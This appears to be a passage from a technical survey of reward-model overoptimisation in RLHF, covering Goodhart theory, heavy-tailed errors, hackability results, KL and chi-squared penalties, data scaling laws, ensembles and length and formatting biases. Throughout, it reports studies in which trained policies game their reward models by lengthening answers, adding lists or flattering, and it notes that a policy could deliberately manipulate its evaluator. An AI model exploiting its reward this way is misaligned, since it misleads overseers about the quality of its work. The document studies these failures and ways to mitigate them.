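| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

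The early trades are worthwhile because revenue and engagement start so low. Later trades lose more than they gain, but the proxy doesn't measure the loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also show that the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and extreme states are always either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure the second condition, for instance when each further unit of revenue is worth less than the last. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention for the other two.

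Earlier, the damage came from the fit, which gave the missing feature's weight to correlated features. Here the weights on revenue and engagement are exactly right, and all the harm comes from competition.

Whether text meets these assumptions depends on the task. In a 100-word summary, a reward for vivid detail can push out qualifications because space is limited. An answer with no length limit can include both, and the theorem then doesn't apply. Some qualities conflict at any length, such as agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting the mistake.

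Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes at their starting values or revising the proxy during optimisation. A KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy because it discourages all changes equally. Baldo and colleagues' growing list of penalties resembles the second remedy.

### Errors with heavy tails

Sometimes the error produces most of the extreme scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When a score is the sum of a light-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error and is weak evidence of quality.

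Gui and colleagues sort the outcomes by the tail of the error, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward and that the true reward has an upper limit. Suppose again that correctness is 0 or 1, with half of the answers correct and a weight of 2.0. The error is drawn from one of three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.64 in every case. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a correct answer.

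| Distribution of the error | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | over 99% | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 92% | 72% | 50% |

If the model's errors have heavy tails, picking the highest-scoring answer from an unlimited number is no better than picking one at random. Neither the correlation nor the result at n = 16 shows this.

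*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for power-law errors, which have heavy tails. The selected fraction should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Even when ρ is 0.99, that minimum is 14%. The rule is meant to ensure that the proxy still tracks the goal among the selected items, so it can be stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to beat random choice. In the table, best-of-16 does well despite a much lower correlation.

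A KL penalty may not help with heavy tails either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting policy. A new policy raises that probability to 1/t but keeps the relative probabilities the same among responses above t and among the rest. Responses above t score 1.5t on average, so the average score rises by about 1.5 for any large t. The divergence, however, falls from 0.082 at t = 100 to 0.0017 at t = 10,000. The new policy gets its extra reward from very rare responses with enormous scores. Nearly all its output stays the same, so its average quality barely changes.

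This trick fails with a light-tailed score, because extreme scores are so rare that making them common requires a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

They then tested whether reward model scores have heavy tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that string 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

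The tests covered two reward models, both small by current standards, and a stronger search might find larger scores. A developer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the score. Heavy tails are therefore a less likely explanation for failures with text than the other causes. Kwa and colleagues similarly blamed errors that depend on quality for the fall that Gao and colleagues had measured.

### Errors that are larger for bad responses

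For text, the assumption most likely to fail is that the reward model's errors are independent of the answer's quality. There are many more ways for an answer to be bad than good, so the model's errors may vary more on bad answers. In that case, picking the highest score can magnify the errors even if they are light-tailed.

Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common and have the same average length. The standard deviation of length is 200 words for correct answers and 400 for wrong ones, because some wrong answers ramble. Correctness still adds 2.0 points and each hundred words adds 0.4. Scores are set so that a wrong answer of average length gets 0. Of the answers that score 3 points, 84% are correct, compared with 67% at 4 points and 19% at 5. The highest scores go almost entirely to very long wrong answers, even though length is normally distributed in both groups.

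Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is normally distributed and its spread depends on the true reward, picking the highest score from an ever-larger pool of responses leads to whichever level of true reward has the most variable errors. If that level is below average, the result is worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked up to 82.8% of pairs correctly. They also tested learned reward models on real responses to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. Failures at the highest scores were rare, and all were in coding.

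Errors can also be both heavy-tailed and dependent on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example in which the worst items tend to have the largest errors, and selecting for the highest score drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

### Why two different rewards are almost never interchangeable

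A developer might want a proxy that differs from the true reward but can never be misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that differ in true reward, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, but not if it can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning just the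 kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1, so the proxy reverses the owner's preference.

Language models always choose responses partly at random, so a proxy reward that ranks single responses perfectly isn't enough. Suppose a good, a mediocre and a bad answer have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always mediocre | 1.0 | 1.5 |
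| Good 60% of the time, bad 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The proxy ranks all three answers correctly but scores the worse policy higher. Best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, would be safe with this proxy, but reinforcement learning might not be.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, then two rewards that each score some policies higher than others are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is linear in its response probabilities, so the changes that raise a given reward fill half of the space of possible changes. If two rewards point in different directions, their halves differ, so some changes raise one reward and lower the other.

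The theorem makes no assumption about tails, noise or independence, but it requires finite sets of situations and actions, a condition that text with a length limit meets. It also requires that policies can vary freely, which is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues count more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences in their setting, and a network with billions of parameters can't adjust each one's probability separately. Strictly, then, the theorem doesn't cover the policies that training can reach. This gives little reassurance, since such a network can still change its output in a great many directions.

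Skalse and colleagues found that a different but unhackable reward always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on a single line. A developer choosing between a few finished models could in principle use such a reward, but it may not be safe for a different list.

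The definition is strict because it counts a reversal between two policies even if training would never encounter either of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked. Errors can also do harm without hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad response a middling proxy score can slow training by keeping the policy near that response, even though the best response scores higher.

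### Correlated proxies and the case for a penalty

If almost every proxy can mislead, developers need to know how far they can safely follow one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose proxies that work for familiar behaviour. The paper requires only that the proxy reward have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the outputs of a base policy, which for a chatbot is the policy before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy.

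A short argument gives a guarantee. Put both rewards on a scale where their standard deviation under the base policy is 1. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = ρ × true reward + √(1 − ρ²) × error

where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The new policy may favour responses with large errors, but only by moving probability towards them. The chi-squared divergence measures this movement:

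χ² = average over the new policy's responses of (p/q − 1)

Here p and q are a response's probabilities under the new and base policies. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that the average error can rise by at most √χ². Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

As long as the bracket is positive, the true reward has improved. The result requires finite variances, and the new policy must not produce anything impossible under the base policy. Language models satisfy the second condition because they normally give every token some probability. The result does not require normal distributions or independence.

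The bound is conservative because it has to cover every distribution with the same correlation, including those in which the true reward soon falls. Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so with ρ = 0.64 the bound guarantees an improvement only up to n = 8. In the normal example, quality continues to rise well beyond that.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, which is to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ². In their theory, λ equals the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). In the two-feature example, λ is 1.2, which equals the spread that length contributes to the score. A developer could estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the base policy's responses, though the ratings would also contain errors.

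The chi-squared penalty is much harsher than the KL penalty on responses that were once very rare. In the heavy-tailed example, raising t from 100 to 10,000 reduced the KL divergence from 0.082 to 0.0017 but increased the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000. The chi-squared penalty on the trick therefore grows with t.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a chatbot, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27. The researchers also reported each penalty at the strength that worked best on the true reward, which a developer normally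 can't measure during training.

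## How much optimisation a reward model withstands

Researchers use a larger reward model in place of human judges to find out how hard developers can optimise a proxy before quality falls. Otherwise, people would have to judge new responses at every stage.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set up this design in 2022. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The team fitted smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to as many as 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were improving.

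Labels from a gold model cost almost nothing, so researchers can trace whole curves, vary one factor at a time and optimise far beyond the point a developer would risk. But the design measures only how the proxy departs from the gold model, not how the gold model departs from what people want, so it counts the gold model's mistakes as quality. For example, one test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

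The gold model and the proxies may also share faults, which makes the proxies look safer than they are. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated the same trained policies with two models, a large reward model fitted to the same human comparisons as the proxies and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not learned from those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further optimisation had made the responses worse.

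### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Broadly, α sets how fast quality rises and β sets how soon the improvement wears off. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

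The formula for the divergence of best-of-n comes from the factor n uⁿ⁻¹, by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u of the proxy score. Averaging its logarithm over the selected responses gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n

This is exact if no two responses have the same score, and an upper limit otherwise.

| n | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
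| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

At large n, drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 to the divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, or roughly best-of-1,400. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A training run can reach that point because, without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly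 with the square of the number of steps.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score.

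A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are weak evidence about today's policies, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

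They also found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. Laidlaw and colleagues did measure a benefit from the penalty, but they compared penalised training with an unpenalised run that ended far below its starting level, so the two results are compatible.

The reinforcement learning curve also describes direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which do not fit a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence.

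### A limit set by data as well as divergence

The 2022 experiments produced no clean rule for the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. For a proxy fitted to M comparisons and a policy with a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. A larger divergence budget therefore doesn't help when comparisons are scarce, nor do more comparisons when the budget is very small.

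Their theory imagines a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs, which the researcher picks without knowing the rewards. Every policy that uses these comparisons to choose a suitable response then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

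The half that involves K is the limit σ√(2K) from the previous section. Its proof starts from a general inequality. If R is the reward minus its mean under the starting policy, then for any t > 0 the new policy's average of tR is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^(tR). For normally distributed rewards that logarithm is t²σ²/2, so dividing by t bounds the new policy's average of R by K/t + tσ²/2, where the earlier calculation began.

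The half of the formula with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the expected reward of an uncompared response is the average. The policy can gain only by choosing among the compared responses. At most about 2pM of them suit the prompt, and no policy can do better than always picking the best of those. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average response instead.

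To prove that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With M = 300,000, that covers 774 responses and reveals their complete order. The policy draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and returns the highest-ranked, which keeps its divergence within K. For large budgets, its gain approaches

σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))})

The square root inside the logarithm roughly halves the logarithm's value, so the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. If the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the loss from ranking errors approaches zero as the dataset grows.

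The law gives an upper limit on true reward but does not predict the decline that can follow with further optimisation. The proof uses each response's expected reward given the comparisons as the proxy, and optimising that proxy never lowers quality on average. A fitted neural network also has systematic errors, so optimising against it can lower true reward.

The assumption that rewards are independent also fits poorly with a reward model built from a few features. If the true reward were a weighted sum of fourteen known features, enough varied comparisons would determine the weights, and therefore the reward of every response, including those nobody had compared, so the limit on M would disappear. Experiments are needed to find out whether the law holds for neural reward models, which generalise less reliably from one response to another.

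### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Their proxies came from another family, Qwen3, and had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A Qwen3 chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were grouped into 300 pairs per prompt. The team fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, then used them to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

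Some runs used labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. Others replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the responses by the exponential of their scores, which is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table shows how well four functions of M describe the results in four of the ten settings. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
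|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

√(log M) fitted the results with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 across all ten settings. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better, and significance tests could not distinguish the two functions in any of the runs with that proxy. The tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The functions are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by at most 4% of its total rise.

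The experiment added data only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so it cannot separate the value of another comparison from that of another prompt. The proxies also had to score responses that no comparison had covered, which in the theory would bring no gain. The theory represents such generalisation only loosely, through p, and the experiment does not measure p. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

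### What ten times the data is worth

According to the law, a developer should increase K in step with log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons then adds log 10, or 2.3, to the budget, whatever its previous size. Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the developer can draw ten times as many samples. For the constructed policy, which can use only log(p√(2M)), the justified increase would be 1.15, or about three times as many samples. The theory does not determine where a real reward model falls between the two.

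The improvement in quality is modest. If p is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 11%. If p is 0.01, so fewer comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, the increase is 18%. The extra data doesn't improve quality if K was already the tighter limit and stays the same.

### Ensembles of reward models

With returns this slow, several groups have tried to get more out of the same comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five proxies to the same labels from different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus λ times the variance.

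Suppose the five models score one response 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another 1.4. Averaging ranks the first response higher, by 1.6 to 1.4, because one model overrates it. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 1.4 to 1. So does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which cuts the first response's score to 0.88 and leaves the second's at 1.4.

The proxies had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and the gold model had 7 billion. With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the plain average still overoptimised, but the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent a decline in the gold score. A single proxy needed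 a penalty twenty times larger, which removed much of its gain. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five.

Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and built reward models on each. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and using five built on different language models raised it to 90%.

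Even in the more varied ensemble, all members shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. The members disagreed too little to reveal these errors reliably because they all extrapolated in the same direction.

When the members of an ensemble use linear scores, their disagreement can warn of over-optimisation too late. Suppose their weights on length average 0.4 per hundred words, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If half the variance of their scores is subtracted from the mean score, the result still rises with length until the answer reaches 16,000 words.

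The models in an ensemble also need a common zero point, which preference comparisons don't set for any prompt. Without one, the lowest of five scores may just come from a model that scores everything lower. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Running several networks takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares one network between several linear layers and takes the lowest of their scores. The ensemble members therefore share most of their features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that gave each member its own low-rank adaptation resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a single model cautious by training it to give low scores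 to the responses that its own best-of-n selection picks, while still fitting the human comparisons.

### Averaging the parameters

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network and averaged their parameters, so that only one network has to run. For linear layers on frozen features, averaging the parameters gives the same scores as averaging the models' scores, because the average of w₁ · h and w₂ · h is ½(w₁ + w₂) · h. The two methods give different scores when fine-tuning has also changed the features. They found that a blend of two networks was at least as accurate as the two were on average, provided they shared their pretraining.

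On a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic judge. The true reward, estimated by another reward model, still collapsed eventually, but it peaked higher and collapsed later as the number of averaged models rose from two to six to ten. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters also reduces the influence of wrong labels, because each training run memorises them differently but learns the same useful patterns.

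The method's main restriction is that it requires shared pretraining, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from separate pretraining. Averaging parameters can therefore do little about errors that come from the starting network. *UMM-RM* extends the idea by training several expert sub-networks inside a reward model and then merging them, which avoids the extra computation of running them separately.

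### Capping each component

When the score is a sum of components, a developer can stop raising each one when further increases no longer help. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2 with two rewards for everyday dialogue. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference, and the other measured whether its intent matched. The researchers used an average of other automatic text measures as a stand-in for the true reward, and this average rose and then fell when they trained on either component alone. The best pair of stopping points differed from the two they had found separately, because the components were correlated.

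Their method then trains the policy to maximise

closeness to the starting policy + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i, θᵢ is its stopping point and μᵢ is a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the component is below its stopping point and falls once it is above. In one version the weight can become negative, which pulls the component back. In another it stops at zero, and the component may then drift too high while the policy improves on the other one.

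Moskovitz and colleagues report that these constraints improved the evaluation score. The constraints control only averages, so a policy could meet a length target and still produce some very long and some very short answers. A cap inside the feature applies to every response.

Finding the stopping points is harder and requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated them from several training runs or searched for them during a single run. Both methods require repeated queries of the evaluation score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied their approach to one learned reward model. It used a gold model to locate the stopping point in several runs and kept the most conservative result.

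*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model as a grader, adjusts weights in a similar way. Each component's weight rises quickly while the component's average is below a target and falls slowly once the average has passed it. This is meant to shift effort from components the model has mastered, such as correct formatting, to harder ones. The targets do not mark points where further gains do harm.

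### Fresh comparisons from the new policy

Developers can also pause the optimisation, collect comparisons of the new policy's own responses, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Collecting fresh data in each of k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the predicted gain. The maximum gain is k times as large and occurs k times as far from the starting policy, so two rounds would double it. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

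Under the 2026 law, by contrast, doubling a dataset of 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 3% if p is 1. The two predictions differ because the law's theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a better policy has no better region to search. If similar responses instead have similar quality, new comparisons can test the kinds of response that the policy has started to write, which the original dataset hardly covered.

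Recent evidence is indirect and less encouraging than the formula. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, the next policy's quality still rose and then fell. They had added pairs to correct known faults, not a new sample of human judgements, so their result does not test the formula itself. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated rounds may also leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots. People who judge the new responses can correct only the faults they notice.

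## How models exploit length, formatting, flattery and verbal habits

A gold model can show that a policy's answers are getting worse, but not which features the policy is exploiting. Researchers have identified several of these features by comparing answers before and after training, or by changing one feature at a time. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues explain that the same few recur because a policy can add length, flattery or formatting more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

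### How much of the gain from training was length

Reward models learn to favor length from the human preference labels they are fitted to. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how a reward model's preference for longer answers affects training. They used three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to the same question. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was prompted to write both the good and the bad replies. For each dataset, the team fitted a reward model and used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 7B policy against it.

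To isolate the effect of length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. A rise within a bin must come from something other than length. The last column of the table gives the share of the total reward gain that remained when answers were compared within bins.

| Dataset | How often labels favour the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Share of gain not due to length |
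|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27.2% |

WebGPT's labels favour longer answers only slightly, yet nearly all of the policy's reward gain came from writing longer answers. The share not due to length was about 2.0%, a rough figure because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths before and after training closer together, that share was 15.1%. Stack's answers started near the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them.

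Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair. Most stayed close to 50/50, but the confident ones tended to favour the longer answer, even when the labeller had chosen the shorter one. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer won may therefore have influenced the models disproportionately.

Next, the team discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, with a score that peaked at a target length. A panel of simulated judges built from OpenAI's models compared the resulting answers with those of the starting policy. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

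The judges may favour long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the length-only policy's. Removing the KL penalty also cut the length-only policy's win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, rewarding length produces some useful detail.

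They also tried balancing the data by length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and 57% of the time the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers, although the reward model's accuracy had dropped from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation and the policy got worse. On WebGPT, it left the reward model only slightly more accurate than guessing.

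These models were small by current standards, but newer reward models still show the bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward for a standard reward model fitted to a popular set of preference pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 in four tests of reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A correction applied afterwards lowered none of the four correlations and significantly raised one.

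### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let the reward model learn about length but kept that knowledge out of the policy's training. Their reward model has two linear layers on one hidden state. One gives a quality score, q, and the other a length score, l. The sum of the two has to predict the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ([q(A) + l(A)] − [q(B) + l(B)])

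Three further terms in the loss help separate q from l. The first penalises correlation between q and token count, the second rewards correlation between l and token count, and the third penalises overlap between the weights of the two layers. After fitting, the developer discards l and trains the policy on q.

The team fitted the model to about 22,000 comparisons. In the test data, labellers had preferred the longer response 66% of the time.

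| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the longer response won | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the shorter response won | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN had almost the same overall accuracy as the ordinary model. When labellers preferred the shorter response, the ordinary model did worse than guessing. ODIN did better on those pairs but somewhat worse on the others. It still got most of the pairs with a shorter preferred response wrong, even though its scores didn't correlate with length.

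GPT-4, which judged the resulting policies, also favours long answers, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared them at the same average length. Policies trained on ODIN's quality score did better at every length from 210 tokens up, and eight students who rated a sample of the answers agreed. The advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues later found that ODIN lowered the gold score on such prompts under reinforcement learning.

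### Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena's votes

Like the French site Compar:IA, Chatbot Arena fits one weight per chatbot to visitors' votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation that then ran the site added four properties of the responses to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each enters as a proportional difference, normalised after this step:

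(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ much more than answers of 500 and 520. The table gives the weights fitted with all four features, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
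| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If the features are normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, being one standard deviation longer raises a response's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. Adding length to the regression reduces the weight on lists by almost three-quarters, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

These weights are small, but including all four features in the regression moved some chatbots far in the ranking. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the regression that adds the number of emojis and how positive the response sounds.

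*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a similar regression to predict which response an automatic judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favored longer responses more than Arena's users did.

### Why subtracting length removes useful detail

None of these regressions can show how much of the weight on length is a mistake. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found in controlled experiments that length affects judgements through the amount of information in a response.

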